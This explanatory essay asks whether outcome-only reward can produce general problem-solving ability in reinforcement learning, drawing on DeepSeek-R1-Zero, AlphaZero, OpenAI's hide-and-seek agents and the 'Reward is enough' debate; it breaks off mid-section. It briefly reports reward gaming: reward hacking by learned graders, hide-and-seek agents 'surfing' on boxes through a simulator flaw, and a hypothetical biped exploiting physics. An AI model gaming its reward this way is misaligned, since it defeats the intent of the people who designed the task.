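# Can outcome reward alone produce general problem-solving ability in reinforcement learning?

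## What the question asks: outcome reward, guidance and general ability

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and receives a numerical score. An algorithm then changes the system to make the behavior that preceded high scores more likely. For decades, researchers applied it mainly to games and control problems in simulators. More recently, they have used it to train language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants, to follow instructions and to get better at mathematics and programming.

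The designer of a reinforcement learning system has to decide what to reward. The simplest choice is to reward only the outcome, such as a won game, a program that runs or a right answer. The alternative is to reward good steps along the way as well. Outcome rewards are easy to produce when a program can check the result. Rewards for steps usually need a person who understands the task, and they reflect that person's idea of how to do it. Researchers disagree on whether outcome rewards alone are enough to produce general problem-solving ability. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and much of it is about what the terms mean.

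### The terms, on one maths problem

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a language model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) prints one that serves well as an example. For a number a greater than 1, find the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x.

Squaring twice removes the square roots and gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0, which has four real solutions that add up to 0. But squaring can introduce false solutions, and only one of the four satisfies the original equation, so the correct answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. A solver who does the algebra correctly but doesn't check the solutions will answer 0.

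A language model writes its solution one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next token. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) puts this in the older terms of the field: the state is the problem and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) counts a whole line of reasoning as one action, which is often a more natural way to talk about a solution. An *attempt* is one complete try, from the problem to the final answer.

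The *reward* is the number that scores what the model does, and the *return* is the total over an attempt. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) allows several kinds of total, including a plain sum and a sum that discounts later rewards. The distinction hardly matters in the maths example, because the reward is 0 after every token except the last, and 1 at the end if the answer is right, so the return is 1 or 0. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered Go and chess, learned from the same kind of signal: 0 until the final step, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

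The *grader* is whatever assigns the reward. For R1-Zero, it was a set of rules. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program compared it with the reference answer. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the code. DeepSeek did not use learned graders, which are neural networks trained to judge answers, for these tasks because, in its experience, they are susceptible to reward hacking. Reward hacking is when a model earns reward in a way the designers did not intend and would not endorse.

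The *base model* is the model before reinforcement learning begins. Here it was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already learned from a very large body of text (pretraining). *Exploration* means trying actions that the policy does not already favour, in order to find better ones. In a language model, it comes mostly from chance. DeepSeek's training drew 16 attempts at each question, which differed because the policy gives probabilities rather than fixed choices. The algorithm then made the attempts that scored above their group's average more probable and the others less probable. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The average success rate of a single attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

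While solving the equation above, an intermediate version of the model reached the fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over. The reward in training depended only on the final answer and the format of the response, not on intermediate steps such as starting over.

### Outcome, process and shaped reward

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result of an attempt. A *process reward* scores intermediate steps on whether they are correct or promising. *Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards meant to guide learning towards the goal, and these need not depend on correctness. For instance, a designer might add 0.2 whenever an attempt reaches the fourth-degree equation, believing that any solution has to pass through it. Here is how the three designs would treat four imaginary attempts.

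| Attempt | Outcome reward | Process reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: squares twice, checks all four candidates, keeps the right one | 1 | every step correct | 1.2 |
| Lucky: squares twice, drops the negative candidates, then drops the larger positive one on the false ground that no solution can exceed 1 | 1 | correct up to the false claim | 1.2 |
| Careless: squares twice, checks nothing, answers 0 | 0 | correct until it accepts all four candidates | 0.2 |
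| Short: sets y = √(a + x), finds that y = x + 1, never meets the fourth-degree equation | 1 | every step correct | 1 |

Outcome reward gives a lucky correct answer the same score as a carefully reasoned one. Uesato and colleagues measured how often correct answers contain faulty reasoning, using a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. They compared a version trained on final-answer correctness with one trained to imitate human worked solutions, which they count as process supervision. The two gave wrong final answers about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%). Among the problems they got right, however, the outcome-trained version made at least one wrong step in 19.8% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the imitation-trained version. The human raters often disagreed about individual steps, so the gap appears real but its size is uncertain.

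The careless attempt does sound algebra for several lines and earns nothing for it under outcome reward. Nor does the score of 0 say which step was at fault. Working out which earlier actions deserve more or less probability, given the reward that followed, is the problem of *credit assignment*. The short attempt suffers in another way. It is the best of the four, and the shaped reward pays it less than the lucky one, because the designer did not think of that route. (Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged; this one is not among them.)

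Process reward comes out well in the table only because the table assumes a grader that can recognise a correct step. Uesato and colleagues had no reliable program for that, so they paid people to mark the first major mistake in each solution. This gave them labels for 1,560 solutions, or 9,856 steps, to school-level problems. They also used final answers alone to train a grader that falls between the categories, because it estimates after every step whether the final answer will be right. Its scores agreed more closely with the human marks on the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. They acknowledge that this may be a quirk of the dataset. If it is not, then a grader can learn something about which steps are good from outcomes alone, and a step-by-step reward does not necessarily mean that a person judged the steps.

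### Verifiable rewards and pass@k

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model with outcome rewards that come from an automatic check of the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, and its version gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for any other answer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is narrower than outcome reward because a program must be able to check the result. A teacher who reads only the last line of a proof and marks it from one to ten is giving an outcome reward, but no program can repeat that check. RLVR's reward is more precise but can be less frequent. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, training on human preferences requires estimating what people want from noisy judgements, while RLVR has a cleaner signal but requires finding the rare responses that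 earn a reward.

How rare they are depends on p, the probability that a single attempt at a given problem succeeds. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems that the model Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. With 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used, at least one success is almost certain on the easiest problem, about 95% likely on the middle one and about 8% likely on the hardest. So on the hardest problem, all 16 attempts would score zero in about 92% of groups, and a method that compares attempts with their group's average would have nothing to learn from. The chance of a success on that problem rises to 39% with 100 attempts and above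 99% with 1,000, but more attempts would not help if the probability per attempt were exactly 0.

A published pass@k figure is normally an average over many problems, and *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) explains that the formula has to be applied to each problem before averaging. Suppose a model always solves one problem and never solves another. Its average success rate is 50%, and its pass@10 is also 50%, but applying the formula to the average would give 99.9%. Estimating p from a handful of samples and then applying the formula also gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and use 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This estimator also assumes independent draws from the model, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows that it is easy to break this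 assumption by counting the wrong thing as an attempt.

Pass@k also doesn't measure the ability to pick the right attempt out of the k. Codex solved 28.8% of the test problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred, but getting the higher rate in practice requires someone to run the tests and keep the program that passes. The grader does this in training, but a user without a grader gets a rate closer to 28.8%.

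### Two readings of "alone"

On the narrow reading, outcome reward works "alone" if nobody rewards intermediate steps. This reading still allows a pretrained base model, a curriculum (a deliberate choice and order of training tasks), and an environment whose structure makes some behaviour easier to find.

R1-Zero is the standard example. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training on human worked solutions because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. The paper calls the result pure reinforcement learning. Even on the narrow reading, that label needs qualifying, since half the reward scheme was a bonus for format and DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering. But neither the bonus nor the prompt scored the content of a reasoning step, so the label seems fair enough. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the trained model,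 describes the same achievement as coming "purely from pre-training followed by reinforcement learning", which is more exact because it mentions pre-training.

Other RLVR work includes more guidance. *Tulu 3* also gave no reward for individual steps, but its model received a good deal of guidance about them in other ways. The model had already gone through instruction training and preference training, and each grade-school maths prompt included eight worked examples to encourage step-by-step reasoning.

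On the wide reading, all the knowledge must come from reward and experience. R1-Zero fails this test because its base model had been trained on a large part of what people have written about mathematics. AlphaZero comes much closer, though only within board games, because it learned without any human games. In the best-known argument on this question, Silver and colleagues hold that trial and error in pursuit of reward could yield most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. People who cite the paper's title tend to omit two of its concessions. Some knowledge may have to be innate, since a newborn gazelle must run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn. Reward can also arrive before the end, and for long or endless streams of experience, they write, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible". Their claim is that reward is the source of ability, which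 doesn't imply that reward given only at the end is enough.

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing these readings. If one person says that outcome reward alone taught a model to reason, meaning that no step was scored, and another replies that the base model already had the ability, both can be right. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide to this kind of training, includes both views. It credits DeepSeek-R1 with showing that "reward alone can grow reasoning" and titles a later chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". These statements are consistent if "alone" has its narrow sense and "grow" means that the model does more reliably what it could already do sometimes. They contradict each other if "alone" has its wide sense.

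### What "general" could mean

"General" has a similar spread, and evidence for a modest sense often ends up in arguments for an ambitious one.

The least demanding sense of general ability is success on new problems of the kind used in training. *Tulu 3* reports this for its 8-billion-parameter model, whose score on grade-school word problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6% after RLVR that included other problems from the same collection. This success takes more than memory, since the test problems were not in the training set.

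In a stronger sense, general ability means success on *new combinations of known skills*. Suppose a model has learned separately to remove nested square roots and to count arrangements of objects, and is then given a problem that needs both in the right order. It has to find a new plan for combining them.

Success in *other domains*, which the training never rewarded, is stronger still. Early reports of it are mixed. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for mathematics, programming and logic, and reports strong results on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but limited performance in writing and open-ended question answering. In the 8-billion-parameter *Tulu 3* model, the average over all evaluations rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, with small losses on tests of general knowledge and safety. According to the paper, a higher average is not guaranteed.

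The highest level is ability at *any task*. Silver and colleagues mean something like this when they describe intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals. No experiment can test it directly, because any finite set of tasks leaves others out. Arguments about this level therefore rely on extrapolating from the levels below.

### Where the positions part

Once the readings are apart, five questions remain on which evidence can bear. In the terms of the example they are these:

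1. If an attempt happens to include a useful step that nobody foresaw, such as going back to check the four candidates, does a reward for the final answer keep that step and make it more common?
2. Will trial and error ever produce a first correct attempt, when p is very small or zero?
3. Must someone shape the reward towards the intended solution, or does shaping mainly rule out solutions like the short one in the table?
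4. When the success rate goes up, has the model gained an ability it lacked, or has it become reliable at something the base model could do once in many attempts?
5. Does whatever it gained carry over to tasks that no grader ever scored?

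## The case that reward is enough

*Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, then all at DeepMind, makes the boldest claim for reward. Silver was central to building AlphaZero, and Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Their hypothesis is that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the single purpose of maximising reward in some environment.

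Silver and colleagues contrast this with the usual approach in AI, which gives each ability its own objective. Vision researchers train systems to label objects, language researchers train them to parse sentences or predict words, and researchers on social behaviour compute the equilibria of games. Combining these abilities in one system has proved hard. Silver and colleagues argue that a rich enough environment makes the separate objectives unnecessary. For example, a squirrel rewarded only for reducing its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. It needs no separate reward for memory, because forgetting where it hid the nuts would leave it hungry.

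The hypothesis in "Reward is enough" is that the abilities appear even though the reward doesn't specify them. The paper explicitly distinguishes this from the weaker claim that a designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, say with a point for every correctly named object.

### Collecting pebbles

In the most extreme example in "Reward is enough", an agent gets one point each time it collects a round pebble. At first it only needs to tell round pebbles from other stones and pick them up, which takes perception and motor control. Once it has cleared the ground nearby, it has to travel to pebble beaches and store what it finds, which takes navigation and memory. Waves and tides move pebbles about, so an agent that can predict them will be on the right beach at the right time. The agent is then limited by how much it can carry. Tools, vehicles and helpers raise that limit,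 but persuading helpers takes language and some understanding of what others want. When the beaches run out, the agent can quarry stone and shape new pebbles, invent better machinery, or build a corporation that collects pebbles. The reward stays the same throughout, but the agent needs new abilities as the easier ways to get more of it run out.

For an ability A, let c(A) be the highest total reward that any agent without A could collect. By definition, any agent that collects more than c(A) must have A. For example, if nobody working alone and by hand can gather more than 300 pebbles a day, an agent that gathers 400 must be using a tool or a helper. Extending this argument to general intelligence requires two further premises. The first is that in environments like the natural world, c(A) is below the highest achievable reward for most of the abilities people care about. The second is that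 a learner will exceed c(A) for one ability after another. The first premise seems plausible, and the squirrel and pebble examples are meant to support it. Silver and colleagues offer the second as a separate conjecture about powerful learners in complex environments.

Silver and colleagues expect the choice of reward to matter little, because many different rewards would make similar demands on an agent. Rewarding battery life or survival might work as well as rewarding pebble collection. On this view, what the agent learns depends mostly on its environment. McGill University course slides on the paper suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title, and add that most environments in reinforcement learning research are definitely not rich enough.

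"Reward is enough" also argues that general intelligence can come from pursuing a single reward, because doing so in a sufficiently varied life requires generalisation. Researchers often measure general intelligence with a collection of separate tasks, but an animal lives through one continuous stream of experience and keeps meeting new situations. A fruit-eating animal, for example, may find a new tree every day, get injured or face a drought, and each time it has to apply what it learned before.

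The pebble agent, however, gets a point for every pebble, so its reward is frequent as well as simple. A strict outcome reward would count the pebbles only once, at the end of the agent's life, and the example gives no reason to think that an agent could learn much from that.

Silver and colleagues also don't think imitation could produce general problem-solving ability. No number of recordings of squirrels collecting nuts is likely to show how to build a nut harvester. Stored data mostly help with problems that somebody in the data has largely solved, whereas an agent that acts can keep testing and correcting the weakest parts of its knowledge.

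### From one reward to grounded rewards

Four years later, language models had arrived, and they had learned mostly by imitating human text. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitation is nearing its limit in mathematics, programming and science. Developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, and existing text does not contain theorems that nobody has proved yet. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn from their own experience over months or years.

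Their argument about where reward should come from also applies to process reward. If an expert scores an agent's plan before anyone has tried it, the score reflects only the expert's opinion, which they call human prejudgement. They think this limits performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. A grounded reward measures a consequence of what the agent does. A person can still supply it, for example by reporting how a cake tasted after eating it rather than guessing from the recipe. By this standard, most process rewards from human markers are prejudgement. A marker who did not recognise the short solution to the square-root equation would have marked it down, although checking the final answer would have shown that it was correct.

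In the essay, Silver and Sutton also retreat a little from the 2021 paper. They still mention the argument that one reward could be enough for broad intelligence, but they grant that a single fixed reward seems a poor fit for an assistant that people want to steer. They sketch a neural network that serves as the reward function. If a user asks to get fitter, the network combines heart rate, sleep and step counts into a score for the agent to optimise. A slower process uses the user's later satisfaction to adjust which signals the network uses and how it combines them. This brings back a small amount of human judgement in deciding what to reward.

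"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) acknowledges that earlier reinforcement learning systems never moved from simulators, with closed problems and precise rewards, to the open-ended real world. Its main evidence that this is changing is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, where a program can check every proof. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. Human proofs were therefore about 0.1% of the total, but training started with them, and their small share doesn't show how AlphaProof would have done without them.

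### The bets of 2026

Both men have since left their employers to act on the argument. According to Fortune (2026), Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, was formed in November 2025, and he became a director on 16 January. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes his aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Two of the company's investors, Huang and Lin, give the most specific public description of the method in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*: "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent is to learn everything, starting with elementary motor skills, from the consequences of its actions in a world that the company builds to teach it.

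That is a bet on the wide reading of "alone". It is stricter than anything in the 2025 essay, whose two recent examples, AlphaProof and DeepSeek's work, both started from human material. Designers would still have plenty to do, since they would have to decide what a world built for teaching contains.

Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, announced in April that it was backing Ineffable Intelligence. In June, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by September the company was valued at $5 billion and had given six new hires the title of cofounder. The published reasoning behind the company still comes from the 2021 and 2025 papers. The rest of what is publicly known mostly concerns its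 intentions, money and staff, which are not evidence that the method works.

Sutton's project is smaller and more technical. In July 2026 he and Khurram Javed, his former student, left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab in Toronto. Sutton wants to rework current deep learning methods from the ground up, calling them "weak and inefficient" in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the focus as learning from experience in real time, with far less computing power. The founders justify continual learning with what they call the big world hypothesis. Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises it as the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations need constant updating.

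The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes Oak Lab's first research post, which deals with noise. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts all of a network's parameters in response to each error, so the network partly learns the noise. Sutton's older algorithm IDBD gives every parameter its own step size, which grows when successive corrections to that parameter point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out. In the lab's tests, a new version of IDBD for neural networks learned the real pattern where the standard method failed. Separating signal from noise is still a long way from the lab's stated goal of a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

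*The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of Sutton's 2025 NeurIPS talk, outlines the larger design. Two of its three special features are individual step sizes and a cycle in which the agent constructs a feature of its experience, sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about, learns a behaviour that does so, learns to predict what the behaviour leads to, and plans with the prediction. The blogger galtay, who wrote up an earlier version of the talk, thought that Sutton was excited about ideas he hadn't totally worked out yet. The cycle is the most interesting part for the question of outcome reward, because an agent that sets its own subtasks has something to learn from long before the final reward arrives, and no person has to decide what the right steps are. Sutton seems to agree with the critics of sparse reward that a learner needs guidance on the way, but to think that the agent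 should provide it for itself.

### AlphaZero

The strongest experimental support comes from three systems, all old by the standards of the field. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports AlphaZero's results in chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero began with random play. After 44 million games against itself, it played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Critics thought the conditions were unfair to Stockfish. In a later match of 1,000 games under revised conditions, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

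Silver and colleagues emphasise what AlphaZero learned more than its scores. Earlier Go researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero, rewarded only for winning, found new openings, learned to play safe when ahead, and balanced territory against influence, a trade-off that nobody had managed to formalise well. In chess, the same algorithm learned other abilities, such as keeping the king safe.

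Its reward came only at the end of the game, but its learning signal did not. For each position, the network outputs a probability p for every move and a prediction v of the final result. Before each move in training, a search ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue and produced better move probabilities, π. Training then reduced

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where z is the actual result and the sum runs over the possible moves. (There is also a small penalty on large weights.) The first term teaches the network to predict who will win. The second teaches it to choose the moves that the search preferred, and this gives it a target at every move of every game. No person provided those targets. They came from the search, and the search could only work because AlphaZero had the exact rules and could try out any line of play without consequences.

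Silver and colleagues answer the objection that a reward signal carries too little information to learn from by arguing that a good agent turns the reward into richer signals of its own, such as predictions of future reward. AlphaZero shows that this can work extremely well when a perfect simulator is available. It is weaker evidence about general ability. The same algorithm worked across board games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, so the network that had learned chess could not play Go.

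### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider, Markov et al., 2019) used a messier environment, in which two small teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could also lock objects in place. Hiders earned +1 at each moment when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything. No agent earned a reward specifically for using the boxes or ramps.

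The agents first learned to run and chase. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them. Some 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and within another 10 million, the hiders began locking the ramps away before the seekers could move them. The researchers expected no further strategies, but by about 380 million games the seekers had found that they could climb onto a box from a locked ramp and "surf" on it to the shelter, because the simulator let agents move a box while standing on it. The hiders then learned to lock every box as well.

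Box surfing is the best example in this literature of a useful behaviour that no designer had in mind. The pressure to learn came from competition. Each team's progress created a new problem for the other, which produced a curriculum that nobody had to write. The agents again received reward at every step, so the experiment tests simple reward more than outcome reward. The skills did not transfer very well. On five new tasks involving memory and handling objects, agents with hide-and-seek experience learned better than the comparison agents on only three.

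### R1-Zero

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the closest of the three to a test of outcome reward in the strict sense. As its accuracy rose, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to many thousands, although no reward depended on length. The version of the paper published in *Nature* (2025) reports that words suggesting reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent over training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after about 8,000 steps. DeepSeek interpreted this as the model learning on its own to give harder problems more thought. Silver and Sutton approvingly quote DeepSeek's remark about the "power and beauty of reinforcement learning".

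Some of this has plainer explanations. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The algorithm may also have favoured length. Liu, Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), point out that its standard form averages the penalty for a wrong answer over the answer's tokens. Each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token one. Training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so wrong answers grow longer. When Liu and colleagues removed this bias, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not drop.

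Their finding about the base model is more awkward for the claim that reward produced the reflection. They gave R1-Zero's base model a set of competition mathematics problems and found that it already produced a fair amount of self-reflection, including "aha" and "wait", before any reinforcement learning. They also found no clear link in R1-Zero between reflecting and being right. So reward made an existing habit much more common, and it isn't certain that the habit was what raised the scores. (Whether training added ability, or made existing ability more reliable, is a matter for pass@k comparisons.)

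The *Nature* version adds two facts that suggest the results of this kind of reward depend heavily on the base model. DeepSeek had tried the method on smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME competition problems. DeepSeek also acknowledges that the web pages in the pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some reasoning habits from them.

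The table lists what each system had besides its reward for results.

| | AlphaZero | Hide-and-seek agents | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for results | win, draw or loss, at the end | hidden or seen, at every moment after the preparation phase | right or wrong answer, at the end |
| Rules | complete, and available to its search | enforced by a physics simulator | answer-checking programs |
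| Search | 800 simulations per move in training | none | none |
| Self-play | yes | yes, between two teams | no |
| Pretraining | none | none | 14.8 trillion tokens of text |
| Format reward | none | none | yes |
| Other help | board encoding for each game | ramps, lockable boxes, a penalty for leaving the area | a prompt to reason before answering |

The two systems without pretraining both used self-play, which gives a learner an opponent of equal strength and therefore a reasonable chance of winning at every stage. Mathematics and most real tasks provide no such opponent, and R1-Zero and AlphaProof relied on human material to get started. Ineffable Intelligence proposes to do without that material in a much richer world than a board game, but none of the three systems shows that this is possible.

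### Objections and replies

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew and colleagues argue that one number cannot represent everything an agent should care about. Animals have several drives, such as hunger, pain and fear, and the balance between them shifts. Silver and colleagues had already written that a single reward can express weighted combinations of objectives. But a weighted sum can rule out a balanced option that the agent needs. Suppose a squirrel has three ways to live, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for food and safety. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the first two scores at least 5, while the third scores 4. A weighted sum will therefore never choose the third, although a squirrel that needs both food and safety should.

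One answer is to make the final reward the smaller of the two totals, so that the balanced life scores highest on a single number. Outcome reward suits this because it is computed from the whole attempt. Vamplew and colleagues argue more convincingly that an agent trained on one fixed mixture of objectives has to relearn when priorities shift, while one that tracks the objectives separately can adjust. They also consider it dangerous to build a powerful agent that pursues a single number. The adjustable reward function in the 2025 essay looks like a partial concession on both points. But the objection is mainly about which goals a reward can express. A squirrel with a badly chosen reward would still need perception and memory, so the objection leaves the hypothesis about ability mostly intact.

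In *Reward is not enough* (2022), Glukhov rejects the whole framework. He traces it to *homo economicus*, economic theory's model of people as self-interested and calculating, and to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement. He thinks reward maximisation leaves out much of what makes natural intelligence work. Silver and colleagues have a fair reply to the comparison with behaviourism, since a reinforcement learning agent can build up and use internal states, such as memories and predictions, which strict behaviourists kept out of their explanations. The objection to *homo economicus* is harder to answer. With enough freedom in choosing the reward, one can describe almost any behaviour as maximising something, so the description explains very little. The hypothesis avoids this problem only when researchers fix the reward in advance and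 then observe what develops, as the hide-and-seek team did.

Herbert Roitblat, a cognitive scientist who works on AI, argued in 2021 that the argument depends on hidden assumptions. The pebble example partly supports him. Reward can favour the wheelbarrow over bare hands only after the agent has tried a wheelbarrow, and something other than reward has to explain why it would think of one. The agent needs a way of representing the world that includes wheelbarrows as a possibility, and a way of exploring that sometimes leads it to use one. Silver and colleagues acknowledge some of this, writing that the abilities an agent develops will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and its built-in biases, and that a good agent may need algorithms nobody has discovered yet. But if the phrase "a good agent" covers everything difficult, the argument supports a weaker claim than the one in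 the title.

### What optimal agents do and what learning reaches

The hypothesis is probably right about optimal agents, and nearly true by definition. If memory helps an agent earn more reward in an environment, the agent that earns the most reward there will have a memory. This is still useful, because it implies that designers don't need a separate objective for every ability. AlphaZero supports this in the limited setting of board games, where it learned to play both openings and endgames well without a separate objective for either.

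Even if the policy that earns the most reward requires general problem-solving ability, a learner may not find it. Suppose an agent gathers 250 pebbles a day by hand. With a wheelbarrow it could gather 1,000, but while it learned to build and steer one it would gather only 50. The best policy uses the wheelbarrow, but a learner that compares each day's total with the previous day's would give up after the first day, unless it explored for long enough or could predict the later gain. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they concede that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They conjecture that powerful learners will still succeed in practice in environments as rich as the natural world.

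Only the conjecture bears on whether outcome reward can produce general problem-solving ability, and the evidence for it is limited to learners that had a perfect simulator, a well-matched opponent or a very large body of human text to start from. Such learners have far exceeded their designers' expectations, but nobody has yet shown the same for a learner with none of these advantages.

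## The case that outcome reward needs help

The successes of outcome reward have depended on a simulator, a matched opponent or a large body of human text, which does not surprise its critics. Some hold that most of the ability comes from prior knowledge, because reward can only select among things the policy already does. Others hold that one score at the end of an attempt is too little to learn from, so a learner needs more frequent feedback along the way. These views are compatible but suggest different remedies. More pretraining would help a learner that never succeeds, while better feedback would help when a learner succeeds but the score doesn't show which steps were responsible.

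### The biped and the mountain

In the LessWrong post *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?*, Chris Leong (2024) asked whether developers could make AI less dangerous by using less reinforcement learning. A reply from a user called porby is probably the clearest short statement of the prior-knowledge position. porby compared two ways to reward a simulated biped: only once it has climbed a mountain 15 kilometres to the east, or at every step of the climb, with even a slightly misplaced toe affecting the score.

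The dense reward is easier to learn from, but it leaves little room for ways of travelling that the designer didn't have in mind. The distant reward allows many more, so a biped successfully trained on it might not walk at all, and might instead exploit the physics simulation to launch itself across the world. But porby thought such training would almost never succeed, because without structure in the environment, shaped rewards or some other guidance, no optimiser with a feasible amount of compute would reach the reward often enough to learn from it.

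Suppose the journey takes 30,000 steps and one fall ends the attempt. A biped that stays upright with probability 0.99 at each step, already far better than random flailing, completes the journey with probability 0.99^30,000, or about 1 in 10^131. At 0.9999 per step, it succeeds in about 5% of attempts, which is often enough for it to learn from outcome reward. Whether outcome reward can work here therefore depends on how well the biped walks before it has earned any reward.

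The obstacle is searching for a good policy, not the reward itself. porby imagined a hypercomputer that tries every possible policy and keeps the best, which would find a successful one without guidance. Real optimisers can't try every policy, and porby claimed that every impressive case of learning from sparse reward had an enormous amount of structure behind it, such as a powerful model of the world.

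In OpenAI's early years, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy worked there on an agent that would operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he says he now thinks the project came far too early, because an agent that starts by pressing keys and clicking at random gets rewards too rarely to learn. Developers train agents of this kind today, but they start from a language model.

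### What the policy can already do

Sceptics of RLVR likewise argue that training can't directly reinforce a solution that a language model never produces. Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, but many correct solutions are so improbable that no realistic number of attempts would include one. They doubt that RLVR could unlock advanced reasoning in just any model, and give GPT-2, an early and much weaker model, as an example. Sceptics such as Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that reward mainly makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

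A weak starting policy may learn the wrong strategy. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a model that has to choose the right operation at each step of a problem. A model that always chooses correctly gets the right answer every time, but one that always chooses the opposite operation still gets it half the time. In this setting, whether training succeeds depends on how often the base model chooses correctly.

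A simpler example with two steps shows how this can happen. Suppose two correct choices always earn the reward, two wrong choices earn it half the time, and one correct and one wrong choice never earn it. If the policy chooses correctly with probability p at each step, a correct first choice earns p on average and a wrong one earns (1 − p)/2. The correct choice therefore has the higher expected reward only when p is above 1/3. Below that, outcome reward makes wrong choices more common, because a correct first choice is usually followed by a wrong second one and earns nothing.

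The claim that reward only selects is true of a single update, but not obviously true of a whole training run, because each update changes what the policy will produce next. A biped rewarded for reaching a hill 100 metres away might learn to walk well enough to reach one a kilometre away, and eventually a mountain it had no realistic chance of reaching at first. porby would count the nearer hills as guidance, which is fair, since something has to supply them. Still, the biped would end up with an ability it lacked at the start. To rule this out, those who hold the prior-knowledge position must also assume that for most hard problems, no such chain of easier successes exists, or no learner will find it.

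### porby and Byrnes on guidance

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to control reinforcement learning agents, replied to porby's answer in the comments. They debated whether the guidance that makes learning feasible also makes the result predictable.

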